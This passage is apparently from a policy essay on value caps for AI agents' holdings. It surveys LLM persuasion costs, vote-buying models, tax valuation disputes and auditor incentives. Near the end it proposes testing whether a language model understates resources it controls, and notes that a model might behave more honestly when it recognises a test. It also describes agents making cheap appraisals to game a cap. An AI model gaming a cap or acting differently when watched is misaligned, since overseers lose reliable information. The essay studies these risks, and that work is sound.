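Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with a persuasive video and with campaign advertisements. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either chatted with an AI that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. A second experiment used a newer model, three issues and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and the chatbot was again no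 more persuasive than the advertisements.

They then paid to find people who would talk to a chatbot, and compared the cost with that of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip:

| How the message reaches people | Cost per person reached | Assumed share persuaded | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
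| Chatbot, through Prolific, a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of the third column. People in an experiment have to watch the video, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of its effect would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14 percent. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1 percent, but assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. At 14 percent, the YouTube figure falls from $100 to about $7, and if the chatbot's effect shrank as much, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530. The price of the advertisements is also uncertain, since campaign practitioners put it at $50 per 1,000 views, while Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10. At the lowest price and the most optimistic expert's estimate, persuading one person with a YouTube advertisement would cost 9 cents.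 An operator could therefore cite the same experiment for any figure between 9 cents and $100.

Newer models persuade better. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people. On the tuition question, the four models in the first round raised support by an average of 20.3 points immediately afterwards, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's short video. If the lasting effect also grew by half and recruiting people cost the same, the cost would fall from $48–74 to about $32–49.

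AI is now more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with crowd workers, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, in nearly 19,000 conversations. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved people's average agreement with a policy 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. When limited to messages of human length at human speed, the AI only matched debaters who had had extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from how much information, accurate or not, it can deliver in a conversation.

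The cost of persuading someone depends on when the appraiser checks, because most of the effect wore off. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. If the 13-point effect in the 2025 tuition experiment shrank in the same proportion, each person still persuaded would cost roughly $130 to $200. This estimate mixes two measures, since one study tracked average agreement and the other counted supporters.

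The chatbot's computing made up only about 5 cents of the $2.39 cost of a conversation through Prolific, and nearly all the rest went on getting a person to take part. Few people took part without that spending. Of the 8,253 Meta users who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 said at least two things to the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach its targets, and that few people outside a paid study would sit through a 14-minute conversation, the median length in their policy experiments.

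This makes the followers in line (d) more important, because an agent that has them already holds the expensive part. But it doesn't settle what they are worth:

| What the appraiser counts | Line (d) |
|---|---|
| One post seen by every follower, at $2.70 per 1,000 views | $4,050 |
| Fake followers at $0.01 each | $15,000 |
| 660 people persuaded, at $53 each | $35,000 |
| One post seen by every follower, at $50 per 1,000 views | $75,000 |
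| Fees for 1.5 million fake American accounts | $390,000 |
| Real followers at $2 each | $3 million |
| A conversation with every follower, at $2.39 each | $3.6 million |

The figure of 660 is based on the assumptions that followers respond to an invitation to chat as the Meta users did and that 5 percent of those who chat change their minds. The two rows for a single post also cover only one use of the account. At the same advertising rates, a year of daily posts seen by every follower would be worth $1.5 million to $27 million. Few accounts get nearly that much attention, and an inspector would need the platform's viewing records to find out how much this one gets.

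### Votes that cost nothing

None of these figures measures control, which often depends on a few votes. Votes are rarely priced on their own, but those attached to company shares can be. A company sets a record date, and whoever owns a share on that date may vote it at the meeting. Investors can borrow shares for a small fee, usually to bet that the price will fall. Someone who borrows a share over the record date gets the vote and can return the share the next day, while the lender keeps the gains and losses on it.

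*Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues, 2007) studied about a quarter of a million such loans by one large American bank in 1998 and 1999. Across 6,764 record dates, the shares on loan from the bank rose from an average of 0.22 percent of a company's shares to 0.275 percent on the record date. The votes were the only obvious reason for the increase. The extra charge for borrowing on that day was indistinguishable from zero, and the study could rule out a charge above about 56 cents per $1 million of shares.

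Votes that trade at a price of zero may still affect the outcome. Christoffersen and colleagues found that when more votes changed hands, shareholders' proposals got more support, management's got more opposition, and shareholders were somewhat more likely to win. This evidence is only suggestive, because they couldn't see how borrowers voted and the link with winning was on the edge of statistical significance. In Britain, the property company British Land complained before its annual meeting that a dissident investor had borrowed 90 percent of the shares that investor was about to vote.

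The price can be zero because it depends on what lenders give up as well as on what borrowers gain. Christoffersen and colleagues think that many shareholders don't know how to vote in their own interest and are happy to let better-informed investors vote instead. This explanation fits their finding that vote trading was heavier where information about a company was more unevenly spread. There were also plenty of shares to borrow. About 90 percent of stocks were lent at the same low rate, so extra demand for one day didn't raise the fee. And a single vote rarely changes a result, so its owner loses little by giving it away, even though someone who collects enough votes can decide the outcome. Buyers of whole controlling blocks, however, pay a premium, as the evidence on private benefits of control showed.

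An appraiser who values the votes by how the share price moves once the result is known may misjudge their worth. *Trading and Shareholder Democracy* (2023), a theoretical paper, finds that a change in how a company is governed can move its share price and its shareholders' welfare in opposite directions.

### A committee for five dollars

A briber can buy votes cheaply even when every voter knows exactly what is at stake and strongly dislikes the result. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) proves this for a briber who can pay more for a decisive vote than for any other.

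Suppose five committee members would each lose $10,000 if a measure passed, and it needs three votes. A briber offers each member $10,001 for a yes vote that proves decisive and $1 for a yes vote that doesn't. A member then faces these results:

| Other members voting yes | Result of voting yes | Result of voting no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (measure fails either way) | Gains $1 | 0 |
| 2 (this vote decides) | Loses $10,000, receives $10,001 | 0 |
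| 3 or 4 (measure passes either way) | Loses $10,000, receives $1 | Loses $10,000 |

Voting yes is $1 better in every row, so all five members vote yes and the measure passes. It would have passed even if one member had voted no, so no vote was decisive and the briber pays $5 in total. The members together lose $50,000. Bribing a single official with the same preferences would have cost more than $10,000, so giving the decision to a committee made it cheaper to buy.

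Agreeing to vote no wouldn't protect the members, because each would still gain $1 by breaking the agreement. The briber could also make offers to only four members, which would produce four yes votes for $4, with no single vote being decisive.

The result rests on strong assumptions. Members care only about the outcome and the money, and can't sign binding contracts with each other. The briber sees every vote, has no rival and keeps its promises. In the 2004 draft of the same article, Dal Bó works out what happens when some of these fail. Applied to the five members, his formulas give:

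| Change to the example | Approximate cost to the briber |
|---|---|
| None | $5 |
| Voting yes itself costs each member $2,000, for example in lost reputation | $10,000 |
| Votes are secret, or the briber can't make offers depend on how others vote | $30,000 |
| The measure needs all five votes | $50,000 |

These assumptions often fail. General elections use secret ballots, and legislators answer to voters who can look up their voting records. Political parties can punish members who vote against the party, which works somewhat like a binding contract. A public vote shows the briber whom to pay, but it also exposes members to blame.

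The weakest point may be that members have to believe the promise, since nobody can sue over an unpaid bribe. If exactly three members voted yes, all three votes would be decisive and the briber would owe $30,003. A cautious member might want proof that the briber has the money, and a value cap would at least count that reserve. But the briber doesn't spend it, so it could use the same $30,003 to back its offers to the next committee.

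Cruder versions of the trick need simpler promises. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, according to a witness, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes this thinks their own vote won't matter and will sell it for less. In the paper's example with three members whose losses are uncertain, the briber can guarantee a win by paying each member about 30 percent of the largest possible loss.

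### Why so little money goes into American politics

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why interest groups spend so little on American politics when the government decides so much. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) updated his figures. Candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, a year in which the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence firms and people connected with them gave $13.2 million, and the government awarded $134 billion in defence contracts. By one earlier estimate, $192,000 from the sugar industry in 1985 preserved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years.

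If the sugar estimate were right, the contribution would be a very poor measure of the influence it bought. Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that it bought much. They argue that if returns were that high, every company would rush to contribute, but 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, the legal vehicle for such donations. The committees that existed gave candidates $1,700 on average, when the limit was $10,000.

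Their own explanation is that most political giving is a kind of consumption, more like a donation to charity than an investment. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion, at roughly $115 each, too little to buy anyone a favour. Campaign spending also rises in line with people's incomes, and in elections for governor it had no separate link to the size of the state's budget. Because politicians can raise money from millions of small donors, interest groups have little leverage over them.

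Campaign contributions seem to have little effect on how members of Congress vote. In nearly 40 studies of congressional voting, about three quarters of the estimated effects of contributions were either statistically insignificant or in the opposite direction from what contributors would want. Ansolabehere and colleagues later followed members of the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994 and found that changes in a member's contributions from business and labour groups didn't change how that member voted.

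Dal Bó, by contrast, offers his model as one answer to Tullock's question. In it, influence is cheap because bribers can exploit the fact that no single vote decides the outcome. Ansolabehere and colleagues object that models of this kind assume the briber has no competitors. Dal Bó replies that a briber can still capture a vote for free if competing costs even a little. The voting records can't fully settle this, because in his model bribers promise large payments but never make them, so the payments wouldn't appear in a list of contributions. That also makes the theory hard to test. The records are the better evidence about Congress, but they are a poor guide to a small committee that meets in private.

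A regulator who sees only a low price for influence therefore can't tell whether the influence is weak, as Ansolabehere and colleagues think it is in Congress, or strong, as in the five-dollar committee.

The same problem affects line (d). Suppose three of the 1.5 million followers sit on the five-member board that awards the buyer's contracts. At $50 per 1,000 views, showing all three a post is worth 15 cents, but their votes could decide a $1 million contract. A price per follower would value them the same as any other follower. Without valuing influence at all, a regulator could instead list the decisions that matter and make the operator disclose any contact between its agent and the people who make them. However, the agent might work out who sits on the board before the inspector does.

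## How far apart valuations of the same thing fall

Most of the ranges for the example agent's holdings rest on invented numbers, but tax disputes provide real ones. A tax authority that distrusts a company's valuation can make its own, and if the two sides go to court, both figures usually become public.

The most relevant disputes are about companies that move intangible assets abroad. When an American company transfers technology or customer data to its own subsidiary in a low-tax country, the subsidiary earns the later profits and pays less tax on them than the parent would. Under American rules, the subsidiary must pay its parent what an unrelated buyer would have paid. A low price leaves less income for the United States to tax, so the company wants a low valuation of assets that have never been sold. An operator under a value cap would be in almost the same position.

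### Facebook's assets in Ireland

In September 2010 Facebook granted its Irish subsidiary a license for everywhere outside the United States and Canada. The license covered Facebook's platform technology, its brand, and its relationships with existing users, advertisers and app developers, including their data. About 384 million people outside those two countries used the site each month. Apart from their scale, these assets are fairly similar to the customer logs and the social media account in lines (b) and (d) of the example.

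Facebook valued the assets at $6.3 billion. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) first valued them at $13.88 billion, according to EY (2025), the accounting firm that had prepared Facebook's paperwork. The IRS later raised its figure to $19.945 billion. In *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the U.S. Tax Court judge chose inputs that gave about $7.8 billion.

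The court used the income method, in this form:

price = present value of expected profits in the territory − present value of what the subsidiary would earn for routine work

The second term is there because the subsidiary shouldn't have to pay for work it does itself, such as selling advertisements. Four inputs were in dispute:

| Input | Company | IRS | Court | Effect of the court's choice on the IRS figure |
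|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's revenue in 2013 | $8.1 billion | $10 billion | $8.1 billion | Down |
| Deduction for future takeovers | None | $9.8 billion | None | Up |
| Discount rate | 19.36% | 14.44% | 17.7% | Down |
| Return for selling advertisements | 21.3% of revenue | 8% on top of costs | 13.9% on top of costs | Down |

In 2010 Facebook's finance team forecast $8.1 billion in revenue for 2013 from the company's existing products, advertising and a virtual currency. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted a more ambitious target and told the team to add $1.9 billion of "Other Revenue" from products that nobody had yet thought of. The IRS used the larger total, and had some reason to, because the board had seen that version and Facebook had told the IRS in 2013 that it was the most likely outcome.

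The court removed the $1.9 billion because no projections supported it and Facebook couldn't have transferred in 2010 what it hadn't yet invented. An investment bank considering buying shares had also cut the 2013 forecast by nearly a third for internal use. Actual revenue in 2012 and 2013 was between the bank's forecast and the finance team's.

Facebook had several forecasts, written for different readers, and the appraisers could choose among them. Facebook had written these forecasts to run its business, but an operator that knew about a cap in advance could put overly pessimistic forecasts in its internal plans. An inspector who asked for those plans would then be working from the distorted forecasts.

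The IRS's expert subtracted $9.8 billion for businesses that Facebook might buy later, but nothing for its other investment spending. The deduction helped Facebook, but the court rejected it and concluded that its purpose was to make a high valuation look balanced. An appraiser can therefore use a concession to make the other inputs more believable, and an inspector who looked only for inputs that favoured the operator would miss the concession.

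Both sides used comparisons to estimate the return on selling advertisements. The IRS's expert surveyed advertising firms and found a median markup of 13.9 percent on costs, but instead used the 8 percent that Facebook guaranteed to its own sales offices. Unlike the Irish subsidiary, those offices couldn't lose money. The company's expert started from the 30 percent commission that Facebook paid to outside resellers and reduced it to 21.3 percent because salespeople handled only 71 percent of advertising revenue. But the resellers worked in Facebook's least promising markets and got no credit for sales through its automated system. The court thought both comparisons were poor and settled on the survey's 13.9 percent as the less flawed figure.

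### Seven discount rates

The argument about the discount rate shows how much room is left even when the two sides agree on nearly everything. Both started from a standard formula:

discount rate = 3.55% + beta × 6.7%

The 3.55 percent is the interest on long-term government bonds, and the 6.7 percent is the extra return that investors expect from shares. Nobody disputed either figure. Beta measures how strongly a company's share price moves with the stock market, and an appraiser can normally calculate it from past prices. Facebook had not yet listed its shares, so appraisers had to estimate its beta from those of other companies.

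The IRS's main expert took the median of eight listed internet companies, 1.178, which gives 11.44 percent. He added two percentage points because Facebook was still private and one because its foreign business was at an earlier stage. The court accepted both reasons but found that only his own judgement supported the size of each addition.

One of the company's experts took a beta of 2.36 from a study of venture-backed businesses, which gave a rate of 19.36 percent. The study ended in 2005 and covered every industry, and its author said he would use the same beta for Build-A-Bear Workshop, a teddy bear retailer.

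These are some of the rates before the court. The last column gives the value of an income of $1 a year that grows by 3 percent annually forever, the long-run growth rate the IRS expert assumed.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Value of $1 a year, growing at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| IRS's main expert | 14.44% | $8.74 |
| Another IRS expert | 19% | $6.25 |
| Company's main expert, first report | 17.22% | $7.03 |
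| The same expert, second report | 18.49% | $6.46 |
| The same expert, at trial | 20.03% | $5.87 |
| KPMG, valuing shares for staff pay | 17% | $7.14 |
| Facebook's original paperwork, and the court | 17.7% | $6.80 |

Raising the discount rate from the IRS's 14.44 percent to the court's 17.7 percent lowers the value of this income by 22 percent, or by 41 percent if the income starts ten years later. A fast-growing company expects much of its income far in the future, so the rate affects its value more than it affects a mature company's.

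The company's expert raised his rate each time he gave an opinion, as his client needed. But self-interest doesn't explain the second row. Another expert for the IRS arrived at 19 percent, although a high rate hurt the IRS's case. These two IRS experts differed by more than four and a half percentage points, so some of the spread is ordinary professional disagreement that would remain even if every appraiser were neutral.

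The court compromised a good deal to reach 17.7 percent. It averaged the beta implied by the IRS's rate with the company's 2.36, rounded the result to 2, and got 16.95 percent. It decided that 18.49 percent was too high. The midpoint of those two rates is 17.72 percent, and Facebook's original paperwork used 17.7 percent, so the court adopted that. This was a reasonable way to settle the dispute, but if either side had picked a more extreme number, the average would have moved too, so $7.8 billion isn't a true value for measuring the error in other estimates.

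### Experts who changed their minds

Facebook had reported a value of $6.3 billion, but its main expert valued the same assets at $8.6 billion in his first report, $8.0 billion in his second and $5.9 billion at trial. He had dropped the speculative revenue, a change the evidence supported, raised the discount rate and changed his method. His final figure was the midpoint between $7.0 billion from the income method and $4.8 billion from an approach based on older tax rules.

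The IRS's figure, by contrast, rose by 44 percent between its first notice and the trial. So each side revised its valuation in its own favour as the case went on. Yet both were valuing what Facebook had transferred on a single day in 2010, and much of what they learned in between was about the dispute rather than what was transferred.

The expert's trial testimony also helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of the inputs. Under the income method, the company's inputs gave $7.0 billion and the IRS's gave $19.9 billion, a ratio of 2.9. Switching from the income method to the older approach lowered the company's figure from $7.0 billion to $4.8 billion, a ratio of about 1.4. In this case, a regulator that fixed the method but not the inputs would have removed the smaller part of the disagreement.

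Even a market price for the whole company did not settle the dispute. Facebook's shares traded privately in 2010 at prices that implied a value of about $30 billion. The IRS's expert argued that his inputs were sound because they produced roughly the same total. Facebook replied that without his deduction for takeovers, the same inputs made the foreign business worth $32.5 billion, more than the whole company. The court drew no conclusion from the share prices, partly because nobody had shown how they related to the forecasts.

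Even the $7.8 billion isn't final. The court left the exact calculation to the IRS and Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called. Bloomberg Tax's *Meta, IRS Spar Over Proposed Transfer Pricing Models in Tax Case* (2025) reports that each accused the other of misreading the ruling. According to *Income Taxes*, a note in Meta's 2025 accounts, the court had not yet entered its decision, and either side may appeal once it does.

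The IRS is also demanding about $16 billion in tax for 2017 to 2019, mainly because of the same transfer, under rules that let it adjust the price in later years. TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025) quotes reports that Meta thinks the first ruling settled the question. The two sides were still arguing in September 2026, sixteen years after the transfer, according to Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*.

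### Amazon, Veritas and what to count

Two earlier cases produced much wider gaps. Amazon's subsidiary in Luxembourg paid $255 million to use its parent's technology and other intangible assets in Europe, but the IRS put the price at about $3.5 billion. *Amazon v. Commissioner* (2017), by the law firm Jones Day, explains that the IRS gave the assets an indefinite useful life because Amazon would base its later inventions on them. The software company Veritas had a similar dispute earlier, over a transfer to Ireland. Kluwer International Tax Blog's *Is Amazon.com Inc. the Death Knell of the IRS Cost Sharing Agreement* (2017) puts the payment at $166 million, based on comparable transactions, and the IRS's adjustment at $2.5 billion, based on discounted future income.

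The IRS lost both cases. Midpage's case summary, *Amazon.com, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner*, reports that the court used comparable transactions to reach a value of about $779 million. That is still three times what the subsidiary had paid. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019.

| Dispute | Low figure | High figure | High ÷ low | What produced most of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas and the IRS | $166 million | $2.5 billion | 15 | Comparable deals against expected income |
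| Amazon and the IRS | $255 million | $3.5 billion | 14 | Useful life, and which assets count |
| Facebook and the IRS | $6.3 billion | $19.9 billion | 3.2 | Forecast, discount rate and return for sales work |
| Facebook's expert and himself | $5.9 billion | $8.6 billion | 1.5 | Method, discount rate and forecast |

The Amazon gap was partly a disagreement about what the subsidiary had to pay for. The IRS's figure included Amazon's trained workforce, customer goodwill and growth prospects. The court held that none of these counted under the rules of the time. Later rules widened the definition to any "resource, capability, or right", and in 2017 Congress added goodwill and workforce to the list of intangible property. The same transfer could properly have a much higher price today, even with the same forecasts.

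A value cap would need the same definition. The operator and the regulator might agree on every number for line (d) and still reach very different values, because one counts only the followers the account has now and the other counts those it will attract. Whoever writes the cap has to decide which followers count, since neither a better valuation method nor a better appraiser could settle that.

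### What such gaps would do to a cap

The ratios in the table compare two interested parties, since the IRS wanted a high figure as much as the companies wanted a low one. For a cap, it matters more how far the holder's figure falls below a neutral one. If a cap is set at C, then

what the agent can really hold = C × (neutral figure ÷ holder's figure)

The court's rulings are imperfect, but they are the closest we have to a neutral figure. Facebook reported 81 percent of the court's value, so an operator that understated by the same proportion could hold assets worth $12.4 million under a $10 million cap. Amazon reported about a third of the court's value, and an operator that did the same could hold $30.5 million.

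A regulator's own appraiser may instead set the value too high. The IRS's figure for Facebook was 2.6 times the court's, and its figure for Amazon was about 4.5 times the court's. Under a rule meant to allow an agent $10 million, an appraiser who overstated by that much would stop the agent once its holdings were really worth $3.9 million or $2.2 million. Nobody would be less safe, but operators could reasonably complain, and courts might side with them as they did with Facebook and Amazon.

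Understatement is a problem mainly because its size varies between operators, as it does between Facebook and Amazon. If all operators understated by the same proportion, the regulator could lower the cap to match. A cap lowered to allow for understatement of 20 percent would still let an operator like Amazon hold well over twice the intended amount, and one lowered enough for Amazon would hold an operator that reported honestly well below that amount.

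### Where discretion enters each method

Appraisers who use comparables exercise discretion mainly in choosing them. The IRS's main expert identified 16 companies similar to Facebook but used only eight. At trial he recalculated the discount rate after adjusting for the companies' cash and debt, and got 17.47 percent with the eight and 14.85 percent with all 16. For the growing income in the earlier table, this seemingly routine choice makes a 22 percent difference in value.

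The sales markups show the same thing on a larger scale. Facebook's lawyers equated their 21.3 percent commission with a 21 percent markup on costs, which is 2.6 times the IRS's 8 percent. Both numbers came from contracts Facebook had signed, one with outside resellers and the other within its own group. The two sides disagreed about which contract covered work more like the work being valued.

Valuations based on comparables differ less when the comparables are closer to the thing being valued. They differed by less than half a percent for the promised payment of $800 and by a factor of about 260 for the customer logs, so an average spread for the comparables method would be meaningless.

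The spread in replacement-cost valuations is harder to judge, because none of the three tax cases was decided on that method. The best evidence is still the British estimates of data investment, where different assumptions about staff time changed the result by anything from 6 percent to a factor of about three. Neutral people made those estimates, so they don't show how far an operator's accountant could move the result with the same formula.

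In the Facebook case, two sets of inputs to the same expected-income method produced valuations that differed by a factor of 2.9. Much of the difference came from the forecast and the discount rate. Useful life mattered less because both sides expected the business to last, but it was central in the Amazon case.

| Method | Where discretion enters | Best available measure of the spread |
|---|---|---|
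| Comparables | Which sales or companies to compare, then the adjustments | 2.6 for the markup on Facebook's advertising sales |
| Replacement cost | Which costs to include, and what counts as equivalent | 1.06 to 3.1 among British estimates, with no interested party |
| Expected income | Forecast, discount rate and useful life | 2.9 for Facebook's assets |

The rows of this table measure different things, so the table is not a ranking. The first row shows the spread in one input, and only part of that spread would carry through to the final price. The second row comes from neutral statisticians and the third from opponents in court. The methods also overlap, because an appraiser who uses expected income still needs comparable companies to choose a discount rate. Some of what looks like discretion in the income method is therefore disagreement about which companies are similar.

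The court decisions don't settle which method is more reliable. In the Amazon and Veritas cases, the IRS used discounted income and lost to comparables. But the IRS had chosen the method that gave it a high figure, and Veritas had based its payment on one that gave a low figure, so each result reflects the interests of the side that picked the method. In the Facebook case, under newer rules, the court preferred the income method but found that the IRS had used bad inputs.

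The evidence suggests that close comparables leave the least room for disagreement where they exist, as they may for reserved compute. It does not show that any one method would hold an operator to a tighter range than another for the logs, the tenders or the followers. An operator that could choose its method separately for each holding would have more discretion than any single row suggests, because it could take the lowest figure every time.

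### Ordinary cases, and appraisers that are models

Companies and tax authorities go to court when their valuations are far apart and a lot of money is at stake. The IRS accepts many valuations and settles other disputes before trial, so the typical gap is probably smaller than in these court cases. On the other hand, Facebook's valuers knew that a team of IRS economists might examine their work. An operator with $10 million of holdings might reasonably expect no one to check its valuation, which could make the gap larger.

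Estate taxes cover more people who never go to court, and executors also have reason to report low values. *A Comparison of Wealth Estimates for America's Wealthiest Decedents Using Tax Data*, by Raub, Johnson and Newcomb, compares the wealth reported for rich Americans who had died with estimates from the Forbes 400, a magazine's list of the country's richest people. The comparison is a useful check on both sources but a poor measure of how much discretion valuers have, because an executor can see private debts that a journalist can't. The two may therefore reach different totals even if they would value each asset identically.

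A cleaner study design compares the values that two people give the same thing from the same information. Different insurers often report values for the same bond, and two appraisers may value the same house when only one of them knows the agreed sale price. Such comparisons can measure the discretion in everyday valuations far better than lawsuits. But houses and bonds are bought and sold, and the people who value them are usually under pressure to give high values, so the results wouldn't transfer easily to an operator that wants a low value for access to a buyer's tenders.

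All of these holders are also people or companies. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a language model values resources it controls and would benefit from a low figure. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give a model a file describing the four holdings in the example and ask it to value them under a fixed set of rules. Half the runs would mention a cap that applied to the model itself, and half would mention no cap. If a model's appraisals typically vary by 40 percent around their average, about 250 runs in each group would usually be enough to detect a 10 percent understatement. A third group, in which the cap applied to another agent, would show whether the model favoured itself or just reacted to the word "cap". The main difficulty is that a model might recognise the test and answer more honestly than it would at work.

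Even a model with no tendency to understate could make the problem worse, because it makes appraisals cheap. Suppose, as in the first example, that competent appraisals following the rules are spread evenly between $6 million and $14 million. A single appraisal then averages $10 million. If an operator commissions n independent appraisals and submits the lowest, the figure it submits averages, in millions of dollars,

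6 + 8 ÷ (n + 1)

That is $6.7 million with ten appraisals and $6.1 million with a hundred. Facebook had to hire professors and accountants for each new opinion, and its main expert had to explain in court why he had changed his. An agent could produce a hundred appraisals in an afternoon and discard 99. Repeated runs of one model would probably resemble each other more than this formula assumes, so the gain would be smaller, but the operator could vary the instructions or use several models. Each appraisal might be honest and correctly done, and an inspector who saw only the one submitted would find nothing wrong with it.

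## Whether outside checks can hold the number

An operator that commissions a hundred honest appraisals and submits the lowest hasn't broken any valuation rule. To get a truer figure, a regulator has to take some of that choice away from the operator. It could appoint the valuer, correct the figure later, add a margin for doubt, have an arbitrator choose between two figures, or take the highest figure that any method gives.

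How much this matters depends on how far apart the defensible figures are. These are the invented ones for the four holdings:

| Holding | Low figure | High figure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) 200 reserved chips | $3.15 million, at $1.80 an hour | $5.26 million, at $3.00 an hour |
| (b) 4 million customer logs | $0.2 million, for storage and cleaning | $8 million, for people to recreate them |
| (c) Sight of the tenders | $0.68 million, for two years | $3.07 million, for ten years |
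| (d) Account with 1.5 million followers | $15,000, at the price of fake followers | $3 million, at the price of real ones |
| Total | $4.0 million | $19.3 million |

The agent's total could be anywhere from far below the $10 million cap to nearly twice it. The value assigned to the logs has the largest effect on whether the total exceeds the cap. If the logs are valued at $8 million, the total exceeds the cap even when everything else takes its low figure ($11.8 million). If they are valued at $0.2 million, it exceeds the cap only when the chips, the tenders and the account all take their high figures ($11.5 million).

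### A valuer the operator doesn't choose

Most companies choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Many auditors charged less than the measurements would have cost, so they probably didn't take all of them. Independent checks indicated that 29 percent of ordinary audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit.

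The experiment covered 473 plants. For half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat fee from a central pool. Technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance. Auditors who worked under the old and new systems at the same time were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution.

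This is good evidence that an auditor's incentives matter, but the researchers introduced all the changes as one package and can't say how much each contributed. The repeat visits are also hard to copy for a cap, because a second technician can measure the same waste water again, while a second valuer of the tenders can only offer another opinion. An inspector could recount the chips, logs and logins, which would at least catch an operator that left some out.

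House appraisals are a closer match, because they are opinions too. Agarwal, Song and Yao (2017), in *Relational Contracts, Reputational Concerns, and Appraiser Behavior*, found that 42 percent of American appraisals came out at or near the agreed sale price and only 7.5 percent below it. Lenders rewarded appraisers whose figures let sales go through. In 2009 an industry code barred a lender's loan staff from influencing the appraiser, although the lender still did the hiring and paying. Among large lenders, the code reduced inflated valuations in refinancing by 16 percent, according to Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao (2019), in *Can Regulation De-bias Appraisers?*

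The code also had drawbacks. Ding and Nakamura (2015), in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct*, compared loans that it covered with loans that it didn't. The share of appraisals below the sale price rose by at least 2.1 percentage points. The share of applications that lenders refused because the house seemed to be worth too little rose by 1.2 percentage points, a large increase given the comparison group's refusal rate of 5.6 percent. Valuations were still too high on average. Ding and Nakamura think the code may have deepened the fall in house prices.

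When a cap limits the total value of the resources an agent may hold, a high valuation can block useful work. A valuer who would be blamed for a dangerous agent, but not for an idle one, has a reason to value resources highly.

The clearest benefit of an assigned valuer for an AI agent is that the operator can no longer shop around for the lowest figure. But two honest, independent valuers could still disagree, because one might count what the logs cost to store and the other what they would cost to recreate. A valuation also covers only the day of the visit, so it would miss a login the agent acquires the day after.

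### Correcting the figure from later income

Tax authorities have the same problem with companies that sell intangible assets to their own subsidiaries, since the company knows far more about the asset than they do. The OECD's *Guidance for Tax Administrations* lets authorities treat the asset's later earnings as presumptive evidence about whether the original price was right, which the company can try to rebut. Hickman (2017), in *Public comments received on the Implementation Guidance on Hard to Value Intangibles*, defends this by arguing that later results may be the only information that doesn't come from the taxpayer.

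The rules allow some honest error. HMRC, the UK tax authority, makes no correction if the gap between forecast and outcome would change the price by 20 percent or less. It also exempts an asset that has earned outside revenue for five years and stayed within 20 percent of its projections.

The American rules for adjusting the price of a transferred intangible are older than the OECD's. In 1986 Congress required the price to be "commensurate with income". Two years later, the Treasury and the IRS concluded that this let them use later results to adjust the price, even if it had been fair at the time of the transfer, as Stevens and Armitage recount in *All In*. The American rules cover every transfer of intangibles, while the OECD's cover only those that are hard to value, according to International Tax Review's *The OECD hard-to-value intangible guidance*. According to Compute Law Blog, a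 price is usually safe from adjustment if actual profits are 80 to 120 percent of projected profits.

There is little evidence of how well this works, because the IRS has hardly used it. *Dreaming of Infallibility* (Bettge, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) says the American rules were "little more than a curiosity" for over three decades. That may be changing. In January 2025 the IRS's lawyers issued a memo on the rules. Unless a listed exception applies, it bars companies from defending themselves by arguing that the original price was fair, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *IRS Transfer Pricing Guidance*. Tax advisers attacked the memo for giving the agency too much power, and an official was still defending it that July (Bloomberg Tax, *IRS Official Defends Periodic Adjustment Transfer Pricing Memo*, 2025). The IRS's $16 billion claim against Meta also relies on this power.

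Suppose the operator in the example submits all the low figures, and the login to the tenders then lasts ten years instead of two. Correcting line (c) to $3.07 million raises the total from $4.0 million to only $6.4 million. The logs stay at $0.2 million because the operator valued them at cost, and the logs produce no separate income to compare with a forecast. Even for the tenders, later income is incomplete evidence of value, because it doesn't show what the supplier would have earned without seeing them.

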